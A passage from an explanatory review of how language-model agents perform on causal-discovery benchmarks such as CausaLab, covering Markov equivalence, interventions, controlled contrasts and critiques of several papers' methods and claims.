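Another control added a hidden quantity that changes after every intervention and shifts some of the variables. The agent sees the shifted values but not the quantity itself. Yang and colleagues tried six settings with ordinary disturbances, which they call off-target, and three in which frequency was one of the variables that could be shifted.

| Disturbance, four variables | Accuracy | Target-weight F1 | All-edge F1 |
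|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.589 | 0.793 |
| Ordinary (average of six settings) | 49% | 0.497 | 0.665 |
| Can shift frequency (average of three settings) | 31% | 0.302 | 0.645 |

The ordinary disturbances made the graphs worse without reducing average accuracy. When the disturbance could also shift frequency, the graphs were about as good as under ordinary disturbances, but accuracy was 18 points lower. Accuracy in individual settings ranged from 40% to 54% under ordinary disturbances and from 26% to 40% when frequency could also shift. Each setting had 50 episodes, so the averages are more reliable than the differences between single settings.

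The effect of a disturbance depends on where it enters the example system. Suppose a disturbance adds 5 to B for the object with A = 1, B = 4, C = 7 and Y = 29. B becomes 9, C becomes 12 and Y becomes 10 + 27 + 12 = 49. The target equation still fits exactly because the agent sees the new values of B and C. But B has changed for a reason unrelated to A, so it is harder to tell whether A affects B. If the disturbance instead adds 5 to Y, then Y becomes 34 while B and C stay the same, and the true target equation no longer fits the reading.

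Yang and colleagues interpret the loss of accuracy as a sign that some correct predictions came from fitting a local target equation, rather than from a mechanism that would still hold when the target is disturbed. The loss alone doesn't show this, because an agent that knew every arrow would also have trouble estimating coefficients from disturbed values of Y. The ordinary disturbances are better evidence, because under them graph recovery got worse while accuracy held up, as we would expect if the answers depended on the target equation and not on the rest of the graph.

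#### Arrows out of the target

The remaining control allowed frequency to affect other properties, while keeping the average number of arrows the same.

| Variables | Can frequency affect other properties? | Accuracy | Target-weight F1 | Target-edge F1 | All-edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 48% | 0.589 | 0.812 | 0.793 |
| 4 | Yes | 56% | 0.451 | 0.733 | 0.606 |
| 6 | No | 24% | 0.455 | 0.679 | 0.628 |
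| 6 | Yes | 36% | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.387 |

Accuracy rose at both sizes, while all-edge F1 fell sharply. The accuracy gains are only four and six answers out of 50, so they could be due to chance, but there is no sign that accuracy fell as the graphs got much worse.

Yang and colleagues say accuracy was higher because frequency has fewer incoming arrows, which leaves fewer coefficients to fit. They say the graphs were poorer because directions were harder to work out across the whole system. Both reasons make sense, but the first doesn't explain why target-weight F1 fell, since a target equation that was easier to learn should have raised it.

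Agents may sometimes have inferred frequency from one of its effects. Suppose Y affects a new variable D, with D = 4 + 2Y for every object. An agent that sees D = 84 can calculate Y = (84 − 4)/2 = 40 without knowing what causes Y. CausaLab's answer format would then require the agent to list D as a parent of Y, which reverses the true arrow. The agent would get the right answer but lose points for both its arrows and its coefficients, which matches the pattern in the table.

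This shortcut is exact only if D has the same base value in every crystal, and in CausaLab the base values of controllable properties differ. An agent that has already solved the target equation also doesn't need D, because B and C completely determine Y in a system without noise. So the shortcut could explain some of the correct answers, but the published scores don't show how often agents used it.

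## Why can the same observations leave the graph undetermined?

An agent can work out the target equation because Y's base value is the same for every object. The base values of A, B and C are hidden and differ from object to object, so the agent can propose almost any arrow between these three variables and then choose base values that fit the records.

### Different graphs, same records

In the true system B = b + 2A, so b is what remains of B after subtracting 2A. Suppose an agent believes instead that B affects A, with A = a + 0.5B. Then a is what remains of A after subtracting half of B, and b is simply B. The agent could also believe that A, B and C don't affect each other at all, which makes every value its own base value. The four records that gave the target equation fit all of these accounts:

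| Object | A, B, C | a, b, c if A→B→C | a, b, c if A←B→C | a, b, c if no arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 1, 3 | −0.5, 5, 3 | 2, 5, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 4, 5 | 0, 4, 1 | −2, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 6, 8 | 3, 0, 2 | 0, 6, 2 | 3, 6, 8 |

Every set of base values reproduces A, B and C exactly, so Y = 10 + 3B + C gives the right Y. The coefficient 0.5 is arbitrary, since any other number would only change a. Each new record adds three unknown base values, so collecting more records never rules out any of these graphs.

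The column with no arrows is close to what GPT-5.2-high apparently submitted in CausaLab's observation-only runs.

To get any further, the agent has to assume something about the base values, usually that they vary independently of each other across objects. Under that assumption, a graph with no arrows implies that A and B are unrelated, and enough records would rule it out, because objects with a high A tend to have a high B. Four records are too few, because the correlation between A and B in the table is 0.68, and two unrelated Gaussian variables would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, in about a third of samples of four objects.

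### Markov equivalence

When the base values are independent, each graph implies a pattern of *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other.

In the chain A→B→C, A and C are related only through B, so they are independent given B. The same pattern holds in the reversed chain A←B←C and in the fork A←B→C, where A and C are related because B causes both. But in the *collider* A→B←C, A and C are independent until we know B, and then they become related. For example, if B = A + C and we know that B is 10, learning that A is 3 lets us work out that C is 7.

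In general, two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same *skeleton* (the same connected pairs, ignoring direction) and the same *v-structures*, a rule Deb and colleagues credit to Verma and Pearl (1990). A v-structure is a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. Colliders whose parents are joined by an arrow don't count because those parents are usually related anyway, so independence tests can't detect that they also meet at a collider. In the example, B and C both point into Y, but this isn't a v-structure because of the arrow B→C.

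The chain, the fork and the reversed chain therefore form one equivalence class. An agent that already knows the arrows into Y still has these three graphs to choose from.

Independence tests use only part of the information in the data, so one might hope that some other feature of the records would separate the chain from the fork. If the base values are Gaussian (normally distributed), no feature does. Let a, b and c be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, where variance measures spread, and compare two systems:

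- chain: A = a, B = b + 2A, C = c + B
- fork: B = b, A = a + 0.4B, C = c + B, where b now has variance 5 and a has variance 0.2

| Quantity | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A | 1 | 0.4² × 5 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Variance of B | 2² × 1 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Variance of C | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Covariance of A and B | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Covariance of B and C | 5 | 5 |
| Covariance of A and C | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |

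Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two systems generate data with the same distribution. An agent with a million records could estimate all six numbers very accurately and would still have no reason to prefer one graph over the other.

However, many records would let the agent rule out other graphs. The covariance of A and C that remains after accounting for B is 2 − (2 × 5)/5 = 0, so the agent could conclude that no direct arrow connects A and C. Observation can reveal which pairs are directly connected and sometimes the directions of a few arrows, but determining the remaining directions takes more than observation.

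Graphs in the same equivalence class can imply different effects for the same intervention. In the chain, raising A's base value by 1 raises Y by 8. In the fork and the reversed chain, it doesn't change Y at all. *Neural Causal Models Under Markov Equivalence* (Ejaz, Pan and colleagues) addresses this problem with a method for bounding an intervention's effect across every model that fits the equivalence class. In this example, passive records can only narrow the effect on Y to either 0 or 8.

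### When observation alone is enough

The Gaussian assumption matters. Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that enough passive records identify the whole graph of a linear, acyclic system with no hidden common causes if its base values are independent and not Gaussian.

For example, suppose a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with A = a and B = b + 2A as before. Four kinds of object are then equally common: (A, B) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3).

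An agent that assumes A→B calculates b = B − 2A. Whether A is 0 or 1, b is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so b is independent of A, as it should be if A causes B.

Now suppose the agent assumes B→A, with A = a + kB. If a and B are independent, their correlation must be zero, which requires k = 0.4. The four kinds of object then have a = 0, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Each value of B determines a, so the two are not independent. The agent can therefore reject the reversed arrow, even though it fits the records, because it violates the assumption that base values are independent. This test fails with Gaussian data because jointly Gaussian variables with zero correlation are always independent.

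Knowing how much the base values vary can also help. In the Gaussian example, the chain's base values all have variance 1, while the fork's need variances of 0.2, 5 and 1. An agent that already knew the base values were equally variable could choose the chain. Simulated data often contains a related clue. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, discuss how variance in commonly used simulations can increase along the causal order, as it does in the example, from 1 for A to 5 for B and 6 for C. They warn that such patterns may be artifacts of how researchers generate the data. In a real laboratory, measuring A in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its variance by 10,000 without changing what causes what.

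CausaLab may fall under one of these exceptions. According to the agents' instructions, the properties range from 0 to 100, and a quantity with fixed limits can't be exactly Gaussian. If the generator draws each crystal's base values independently, the linear graphs are identifiable in principle from enough records. The instructions don't specify the distribution, so the sampling rule in the code that Yang and colleagues released is needed to tell whether the graphs can't be determined from any number of observations or only from the few records they provided.

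### Undetermined, or not attempted?

An arrow may be missing from GPT-5.2-high's graphs because no amount of observation could have revealed it, because 20 records were too few, or because the model didn't search for it. Setting aside the non-Gaussian exception, the published averages roughly indicate how many missing arrows each explanation could account for.

A four-variable system has three properties besides frequency. If every pair of these properties has an arrow between them, there are six possible causal orders, and the six resulting graphs are Markov equivalent. Independence tests can determine directions among the properties only if they form a v-structure, in which two properties point into the third and have no arrow between them. The four-variable graphs average 4.54 arrows over 6 pairs, so a given pair has an arrow about 76% of the time. If arrows are spread evenly, the chance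 of a v-structure is about 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.14. So in about six out of seven four-variable systems, independence tests would not have determined any direction among the properties.

The six-variable systems, by contrast, have five properties, which make ten groups of three, and a given pair has an arrow about 59% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.14 v-structures per group, or about 1.4 per system. In most of these systems, a passive observer with enough data could therefore probably establish the direction of a few arrows between properties. GPT-5.2-high seems to have reported almost none of these arrows.

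With so few records, the model would have struggled to find relationships between properties. At the conventional 5% significance level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant with 5 records, and about 0.44 with 20. Because the threshold drops so much, a model that was testing for these relationships should have found at least a few more arrows with 20 records than with 5, but its recall was 0.316 in both conditions. We would expect this if the graph couldn't be determined, or if the model solved the target equation and stopped there. The six-variable systems make the second explanation more likely, at least for some of the missing arrows.

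CausaLab accepts only directed arrows, so its graph scores can't distinguish an agent that recognizes a direction is undetermined from one that never considered the question. Deb and colleagues let agents submit undirected connections. In a small side experiment, they gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only a table of correlations and the spread of each variable, and the prompt asked the models to withhold directions when uncertain. The models scored about 70% on the skeleton and 0 on directed arrows. This suggests that language models can sometimes identify many of the connected pairs while declining to orient any of them.

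### How interventions settle the directions

CausaLab's shift interventions distinguish graphs that passive records can't. Start from object 1, with A = 1, B = 2, C = 2 and Y = 18, and raise b by 1. The Markov equivalent graphs now imply different readings:

| Graph | Equations that fit the Gaussian data | A, B, C, Y after raising b by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | B = b + 2A, C = c + B | 1, 3, 3, 22 |
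| A←B→C | A = a + 0.4B, C = c + B | 1.4, 3, 3, 22 |
| A←B←C | A = a + 0.4B, B = b + 0.83C | 1.4, 3, 2, 21 |

The machine returns (1, 3, 3, 22), so only the chain survives.

The agent doesn't need to start with a list of candidates, because it can read the arrows directly from two experiments on the same object:

| Experiment | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Raise b by 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
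| Raise a by 1 instead | 2 | 4 | 4 | 26 |

Raising b left A unchanged, so B doesn't affect A. It also raised C by 1. This effect couldn't have gone through A, which didn't change, or through Y, which doesn't affect the properties, so there must be an arrow B→C with a coefficient of 1.

Raising A increased B by 2. Since B affects C and the graph has no cycles, C can't affect B, so A's effect on B didn't pass through C. The graph therefore has an edge A→B with a coefficient of 2.

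C also rose by 2 when the agent raised A, but all of that change came through B, so there is no arrow A→C. Liu and colleagues calculate the total effect of one variable on another in a linear system by multiplying the coefficients along each route between them and adding the products. The route A→B→C contributes 2 × 1 = 2, which leaves a direct effect of 2 − 2 = 0.

The subtraction also detects a direct effect that an indirect one cancels out, a possibility Liu and colleagues point out. Suppose A did have a direct effect on C, with a coefficient of −2. Raising A by 1 would then raise C by 2 through B and lower it by 2 directly, so C wouldn't change. An agent that only checked whether C moved would miss the arrow from A to C, but one that subtracted the effect through B would get 0 − 2 = −2 and include it.

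A hard intervention on B would have settled the same directions here, since A would again stay the same while C changed. When a hidden variable affects several of the visible ones, a hard intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes, can reveal more than one that only shifts it.

### How many interventions the agent needs

What the agent learns from an experiment depends on which variable it changes. Suppose the agent had raised only c by 1, giving (1, 2, 3, 19). A and B don't change, so C doesn't affect them. If the agent knows from many records that B and C are connected, the arrow must be B→C. But the experiment doesn't reveal the direction between A and B, so the chain and the fork both remain possible.

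Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) gave the general theory of which graphs an agent can't distinguish after a given set of interventions. Such graphs belong to the same *interventional Markov equivalence class*. Intervening on a variable determines the direction of every edge that touches it, and those directions may determine others. For example, raising A establishes A→B. B→C then follows without another experiment, because C→B would create a v-structure that the independence pattern rules out.

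Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines showed in 2006 that, with perfect data and no hidden common causes, N − 1 experiments are enough to determine the graph of N variables when each experiment changes only one variable. They showed separately that about log₂ N + 1 experiments are enough if each can change any number of variables at once. For six variables, five experiments are enough when each changes one variable, as in CausaLab, and four are enough when each can change several.

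These results assume that the agent also knows the independences, which take many records to establish. CausaLab's agents have few records, but their noiseless readings make up for this. Shifting each property once shows its total effect on every other variable, and the agent can then calculate all the direct effects by subtraction, as it did for A and C. A six-variable system has five properties besides frequency, so five well-chosen shifts provide enough information to determine the complete graph, if the agent can adjust all five properties. In a noiseless linear system, further experiments can confirm earlier results but add little new information, which may be why allowing GPT-5.2-high more than five experiments barely improved its graphs.

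Noise makes interventions less reliable. Deb and colleagues tested PC, a standard algorithm that uses independence tests to find the skeleton and then orients whatever arrows the v-structures allow. From observations alone, PC recovered 10% of the true arrows with their directions. Adding a simple rule for choosing interventions raised this to 33%. The skeleton score was 62.1% both times, because the interventions only oriented connections PC had already found. Precision fell from 83% to 67% because small, noisy samples caused PC to orient some arrows the wrong way.

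### The graphs CausaLab's agents left open

Yang and colleagues counted the graphs remaining in the interventional equivalence class after each agent finished its own experiments. A count of 1 means the experiments left only one graph.

| Model | Graphs left open, 3 variables | Graphs left open, 4 variables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-high | 1.48 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.92 | 4.54 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that even in simple systems, high task success doesn't mean an agent has collected enough evidence to single out one model. With three variables, all 50 of GPT-5.2-high's graphs were correct, which is odd because by this count its experiments had often left more than one possibility.

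GPT-5.2-high is very unlikely to have identified every graph correctly by luck. An average of 1.48 candidate graphs over 50 episodes means 24 more candidates than episodes. If 24 episodes had two candidates each, a model choosing at random would get every one right about once in 17 million attempts. Even if the extra candidates were concentrated in as few episodes as possible, the chance would be below 1 in 5,000, because three-variable classes contain at most six graphs. Either the model relied on an assumption that happened to hold in every system, or it had evidence that the count leaves out.

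The special role of frequency may narrow the set of possible graphs. Take a system with only B, C and the frequency Y, where C = c + B and Y = 10 + 3B + C, and suppose the agent raises only b, the base value of B. Both C and Y change, so B's two arrows must point to them. By the standard definition, the direction of the arrow between C and Y is still undetermined, so the equivalence class contains two graphs. But the agent's instructions define a property's value as its base value plus "causal influences from other properties", which excludes frequency as a cause. An agent that takes this definition literally has only one graph left, the one where C causes Y.

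The standard definition also ignores the exact sizes of the changes. It depends on which variables the agent intervened on and which independences hold. But an agent in a noiseless system can use the numerical values to solve equations, as it does for the target.

The count can also be too low, because it treats the skeleton as known. Suppose that in the same small system the agent raises only c, and B doesn't change. If B and C are known to be connected, as the definition assumes, the arrow must be B→C, so the count is 1. But B would also have stayed the same if there were no arrow between B and C, and the two prior records that CausaLab's agents had in these runs can't rule that out. An agent that reported B→C here would be right, and a count of 1 would seem to justify its answer, but the agent wouldn't have enough evidence to establish it.

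A stricter count would list every graph consistent with the exact readings an agent had collected and the information in its instructions. CausaLab's instructions to agents already explain how to use a similar list of candidate graphs, filtered by the collected data, if the environment supplies one. Applying such a filter to the final step of each saved run would show which correct graphs the agents had established and which they had partly guessed.

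## Do agents recover the graph once they can intervene?

In CausaLab, agents recover much more of the graph when they can intervene. GPT-5.2-high's all-edge F1 on six-variable systems rose from 0.47 to 0.79 once it could run five experiments. But CausaLab gives agents exact readings, and results were less encouraging in two later benchmarks with noisy data. In the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark, interventions greatly improved a simple algorithm's graphs but did not reliably help two language models when they worked from the raw data. In Causal Discovery Bench, many models rarely ran the kind of experiment that would have answered the question.

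### Interventions that helped an algorithm more than the models

Deb and colleagues tested agents on linear systems of four to seven variables with Gaussian noise. An agent received 15 to 50 records and could then force one variable at a time to a value it chose. Each of these hard interventions returned 10 to 25 new samples. At the end, the agent submitted a graph and could leave connections in it undirected.

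For comparison, Deb and colleagues ran the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables and removes a connection if the two are independent, either outright or conditional on some of the others. For the chain A→B→C, PC would remove the connection between A and C but leave the other two undirected, because the chain has no v-structure.

A greedy rule then chooses the interventions. It picks the variable with the most undirected connections and sets it to 3 above its usual average. If a connected variable's average moves by more than 0.5, the rule points the arrow at that connected variable. Otherwise, it points the arrow at the variable it set. In the chain, it would pick B. Raising B by 3 raises C by about 3 and leaves A roughly unchanged, so a single intervention gives both A→B and B→C.

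The table shows F1 over directed arrows, averaged over 48 systems:

| Method | Records only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC (greedy rule for interventions) | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4, raw data | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, raw data | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4, statistical tools | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, statistical tools | 15.0% | 28.0% |

With raw data, GPT-5.4's score hardly changed and was no better than that of random graphs. Sonnet's score fell, but this is weak evidence that interventions hurt it, because its SHD improved slightly, from 7.46 to 7.25. Deb and colleagues also tested the drops in Sonnet's F1 that they highlighted at two difficulty levels, and neither was statistically significant with eight systems per level.

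The models did benefit from interventions when they had tools for calculating correlations and testing independence. Sonnet's F1 nearly doubled. However, the models with tools had scored low when they could only observe, because they directed few arrows, and even after intervening they scored lower than the same models working from raw data.

Sonnet outscored PC on the hardest level, which has seven variables, 15 records and 10 samples per intervention. Sonnet scored 31.9% from raw data, while PC scored 15.2% with interventions.

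Noise is the most likely reason these results differ from CausaLab's. A CausaLab agent changes one property of a crystal and then reads the same crystal again, so anything else that changes is an effect of the intervention. In Deb and colleagues' benchmark, an intervention returns fresh samples, and every variable's average moves a little whether or not the intervention affected it. Suppose A has a variance of 1 and the agent compares 25 records with 15 samples taken after an intervention on B. Even if B has no effect on A, A's average will move by more than 0.5 about one time in eight, and the greedy rule would then reverse the arrow. The models also couldn't run code, so with raw data they had to compare columns of noisy numbers unaided.

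The drop in GPT-5-mini's all-edge F1 under CausaLab's hidden disturbances is consistent with this explanation.

The kind of intervention probably matters less, because hard and shift interventions both reveal which variables are downstream of the one the agent changes. Tight budgets may matter more, although Deb and colleagues concluded that budgets rarely limited the models, and the models with statistical tools seldom intervened at all. Deb and colleagues allowed at most two more interventions than the minimum needed to determine every causal direction with perfect data, so an agent had little room to repeat a doubtful experiment. CausaLab's agents could run at least one experiment per property. The two benchmarks also used different models and prompts, which could account for some of the difference.

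### Total effects, direct effects and controlled contrasts

Liu and colleagues asked agents only for the parents of an outcome Y and the size of each parent's effect. To run an experiment, the agent chooses one or more variables and two settings for them. The simulator randomly assigns half of the sampled instances to each setting, and the agent compares the average Y in the two halves.

The meaning of that comparison depends on what happens to the other variables. In the example system (B = b + 2A, C = c + B, Y = 10 + 3B + C), raising a variable by 1 has these effects on Y:

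| Variable raised by 1 | Other variables free to respond | Other variables held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The middle column gives the *total effect*, which includes any influence through other variables. The right-hand column gives the *direct effect*, which is zero for any variable that isn't a parent. An agent can measure a direct effect with a *controlled contrast*, which changes one candidate cause and holds the others fixed.

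Take the object with A = 1, B = 4, C = 7 and Y = 29. If the agent raises A to 2 and does nothing else, B rises to 6, C to 9 and Y to 37. The agent might conclude that A is a parent of Y. If it also holds B at 4 and C at 7, Y stays at 29, which shows that A has no direct effect on Y.

CausaLab's agents could change only one property at a time, so they had to work out direct effects by subtraction. This is easy with exact readings, but with noisy ones each subtraction combines the errors of two estimates, which makes a controlled contrast more useful.

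### Is the problem the evidence or the reasoning?

Liu and colleagues ran 3,802 episodes with 13 models. In one test, they separated interpreting evidence from collecting it by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 passive records and ready-made experimental results for 15 systems. The model found exactly the right parents in 14 of the 15 systems when the results came from controlled contrasts, and in 9 when the experiments left the other variables free.

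The uncontrolled results were accurate but weak evidence. The model could have compensated by analysing the passive records or running more experiments, but it apparently failed to do so in about a third of the systems. With only 15 systems, the gap between 14 and 9 is suggestive but not conclusive.

In another test, Liu and colleagues showed the same model the true graph and asked only for the size of each effect. The model now had the information it needed to decide which variables to hold fixed, but it ran no controlled contrasts in 15 episodes.

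They also checked what evidence the agent had gathered about each wrong arrow in the scored episodes. By their count, 94.5% of the errors arose before the final inference. Typically, the agent had never tested the variable, had tested it without controls, or had used too few samples.

This figure may overstate how often the errors came from missing experiments. Liu and colleagues' method for tracing errors counts only experiments as tests, so it labels a variable "never tested" even if the agent judged it by running a regression on passive records. Regression is a legitimate way to find the parents here, because the agent can see every relevant variable and the equations are linear. If an agent ran a regression and misread the result, the method would record that inference error as missing evidence.

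Comparing types of graph gives clearer evidence that controls matter. Uncontrolled experiments accounted for 44% of errors in graphs with variables between a cause and the outcome, but only 1% in graphs without them, where the total and direct effects are the same.

As Liu and colleagues increased the number of variables in the graph from 6 to 18, the average number that Claude Sonnet 4.6 left unresolved rose from 4.6 to 8.5. Among the variables it did resolve, it found a similar share of the true parents at every size. The model never found the exact set of parents in this test, even with six variables.

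### What made agents experiment better

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to improve the agents without changing the models.

| Change | Exact parent sets | Use of controlled contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times the budget | Rose from 17% to 78% | None below the largest budget; in 15% of episodes at the largest |
| Limit on the size of each purchase | Rose from 21% to 64% | Rose from 22% to 73% of episodes |
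| Written procedure (three models) | 87%, 73% and 40% | Rose from none to between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode |

The larger budget made the agent test more variables, but not with better experiments. Errors from never testing a variable fell from 90% of all errors to none, while errors from testing without controls rose from 6% to 81%. (Only 16 errors remained at the largest budget, so the second figure is rough.)

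Giving the agent basic statistical tools improved accuracy by a similar amount without increasing the budget. The agent used the tools to analyse passive records, which use less of the budget than experiments, and it still ran almost no controlled contrasts. GPT-5.2-high also found the target's parents without experimenting in CausaLab's observation-only runs.

The limit on purchases helped because agents chose poor sample sizes. Liu and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of samples each half of an experiment needs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

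- samples per half = 16 × noise variance ÷ (smallest effect)²

With a noise variance of 0.1 and a smallest effect of 0.5, this gives 16 × 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 6.4. Buying more samples than that for one variable uses up budget the agent could spend on another. The agents did best with a limit of 7 samples per purchase, close to the 6.58 that the formula gives for those systems.

The three models given the written five-step procedure in their prompt all ran controlled contrasts, which they had never done on their own. They were still less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, which runs controlled contrasts without being told to and found the exact parents in all 15 systems. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompting can install the behavior but not the capability.

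The paper's own results make that conclusion look too strong. Two other models that ran controlled contrasts unprompted found the exact parents in only 60% and 53% of systems, lower rates than two of the three models that followed the written procedure. With only 15 systems, even GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

The benchmark's default budget was large enough for a competent experimenter to identify the parents. Liu and colleagues wrote a fixed statistical procedure that screens the variables using passive records, runs one controlled contrast per candidate and applies a significance test to each result. At the default budget, the procedure found the exact set of parents in 299 of 300 trials.

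Choosing a relevant variable to test may no longer be the main difficulty for the strongest recent models. Chen and colleagues, whose agents repair failing production systems, recorded which experiments each agent ran. GPT-6 Astra tested at least one control that affected the fault, changing nothing else, in 94% of episodes. But it tried a working repair in only half of them. When it didn't, it had usually missed a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control on its own in just 59% of episodes. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, compared with an average of 53% for GPT-6 Astra.

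### Stopping without checking

Yang and colleagues blame many of the failures in CausaLab on agents that stop experimenting too early. But GPT-5-mini left about half of its allowed experiments unused in both successful and failed runs, so the unused experiments don't explain why some runs failed.

Half the budget was also more than enough. With four variables, an agent could run up to 12 experiments but needed only three well-chosen ones. An agent that ran six and still got the wrong answer had either chosen its experiments badly or misinterpreted the results.

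Yang and colleagues' better evidence comes from comparing each agent's final hypothesis with the data it had already collected. The hypothesis matched the data 90.8% of the time in successful runs and 45.6% of the time in failed runs, according to the project's web page, CausaLab's *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery*.

Some difference is inevitable, since an agent with the wrong equation will usually fail both the task and the comparison. But the difference is large enough to show that many agents already had enough evidence to reject their hypothesis. For example, an agent that believes Y = 10 + 2B + 2C would calculate 32 for an object with a recorded value of 29. Without noise, one such mismatch proves the equation wrong, and the agent can find it without running another experiment.

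Yang and colleagues therefore had the agent check its final hypothesis against its data before committing to an answer. Accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48% to 60%, or six more successes in 50 episodes. That gain could be chance, but the check adds little work and there is a clear reason to expect it to help.

The check is less certain to improve the graph. If an agent reports only B→Y and C→Y, with the right coefficients, its frequency equation will fit every reading. To notice the missing arrow A→B, the agent would have to test whether its graph also explains why B changed when the agent raised A. Yang and colleagues report a gain in accuracy, not in graph recovery.

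More recent agents also accept explanations too readily. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tested agents on 52 tasks built from real laboratory records, in which the agents design their own experiments. Claude Opus 5.5's most common error of judgement was accepting a mechanism without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. Some of the tasks make this error easy to make. For example, all the samples measured on one date may come from one batch, so an apparent effect of the date could be due to the batch.

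For some agents, the limits on experiments and memory do matter. Chen and colleagues found that doubling the allowance from 15 experiments to 30 raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's repairs that passed both checks by 13 percentage points. Their agents normally see only the latest result and their own notes, so they can't check a hypothesis against results no longer in view. Showing GPT-6 Astra the full history instead raised its share from 41% to 56%.

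### Letting a Bayesian update choose the graph

If models are poor at choosing between graphs, another program could choose for them. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) proposes one such method, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO).

The language model first proposes a set of candidate graphs, eight in the experiments. A separate program then finds the yes/no question that would best divide them, such as "Does C change if we force A to a new value?" The model answers the question three times, and the program takes the majority answer. The program multiplies the probability of each graph consistent with that answer by 0.9 and the probabilities of the others by 0.1, then rescales them all to add up to 1. It keeps choosing questions and updating the probabilities until one graph is almost certain, or stops after 20 questions.

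Suppose the candidates are the chain A→B→C, the fork A←B→C and the reversed chain A←B←C, each with a probability of one third. The program prompts the model to say whether A changes if we force B. The answer is no under the chain and yes under the other two graphs. If the model answers "no", the chain's probability rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. The program then prompts the model to say whether B changes if we force A, which is true only under the chain. A "yes" raises the chain's probability to about 0.98.

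The update is sound if the answers come from experiments. Roy and Parbhoo's tests instead use a task from an existing benchmark, Corr2Cause, that gives the model a written list of which variables are correlated and which are independent. The model answers the questions about interventions by reasoning from that list, and nobody changes a variable or takes a new measurement.

This undermines the method's guarantee of finding the true graph. The guarantee assumes that the model answers each question correctly more than half the time, and this assumption fails for exactly the graphs that only an intervention can distinguish. The chain and the fork, for example, imply the same independences, so the model gets the same list for both. When asked whether forcing A changes C, it must therefore be equally likely to answer "yes" whichever graph is true. A model that is right 90% of the time for the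 chain is right only 10% of the time for the fork.

The guarantee also requires that the true graph be among the candidates and that the model's mistakes be independent. If the model misreads the list, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and each repetition then makes the program more confident in the wrong graph.

#### The impossibility theorem

Roy and Parbhoo also claim to prove that fine-tuning, preference training and examples in the prompt can't teach a model to distinguish between graphs that produce very similar data. Their theorem treats the model as a scoring rule that multiplies a fixed representation of each answer by a set of weights. It limits the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer:

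- difference in scores ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

B is the maximum size of the weights, κ is the maximum size of the representations, and δ is small when the two representations are very similar. If B and κ are both 1, the limit is 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, so the model becomes less able to separate the answers.

There are several problems with using this result to explain why language models fail.

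- The theorem assumes that training leaves the representations essentially fixed, a condition known as *lazy training*. A network that learns new representations falls outside the theorem. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge this possibility but don't show that it would fail.
- A small difference in scores can still favour the right answer. The theorem rules out a large margin between the answers, not a correct choice.
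- The proof needs the two representations to have the same length, which the theorem doesn't require. If one representation is exactly twice the other, they point in the same direction and δ is 0. The formula then says that their scores must be equal, but the rule can give one answer twice the score of the other. An extra assumption would repair this, but the theorem is false as stated.

The chain and the fork in Roy and Parbhoo's main example are Markov equivalent by the standard definition, though Roy and Parbhoo say they are not and that they need opposite answers. Corr2Cause counts a claim as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the listed correlations and independencies. "A is a direct cause of B" holds in the chain but not in the fork, so the right answer is "no" in both cases, and a model can give it without telling the two graphs apart.

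#### What the experiments support

Fine-tuning works well on Corr2Cause's small graphs of up to six variables. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model, scored an F1 of 92.0%. A-CBO scored 93.2% with the much stronger GLM-5.1, but only 72.6% with LLaMA-7B.

On graphs with 7 to 24 variables, A-CBO with GLM-5.1 did much better than fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-Large. But RoBERTa-Large has only 355 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method or the model accounts for the difference. Roy and Parbhoo also describe this larger test set inconsistently. They say the right answer is always "no", which would let a program that always answers "no" score 100%, but their statistics list between 16% and 46% of the examples as positive.

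The best evidence for A-CBO compares the same model with and without it. On the original benchmark, GLM-5.1's F1 was 34.2% when it answered directly and 93.2% with A-CBO. Breaking the problem into small questions and combining the answers systematically seems to help a lot, although A-CBO also lets the model answer up to 60 questions instead of one. The gain is in reasoning about independences the model is given, so it doesn't show that A-CBO would help an agent learn from interventions.

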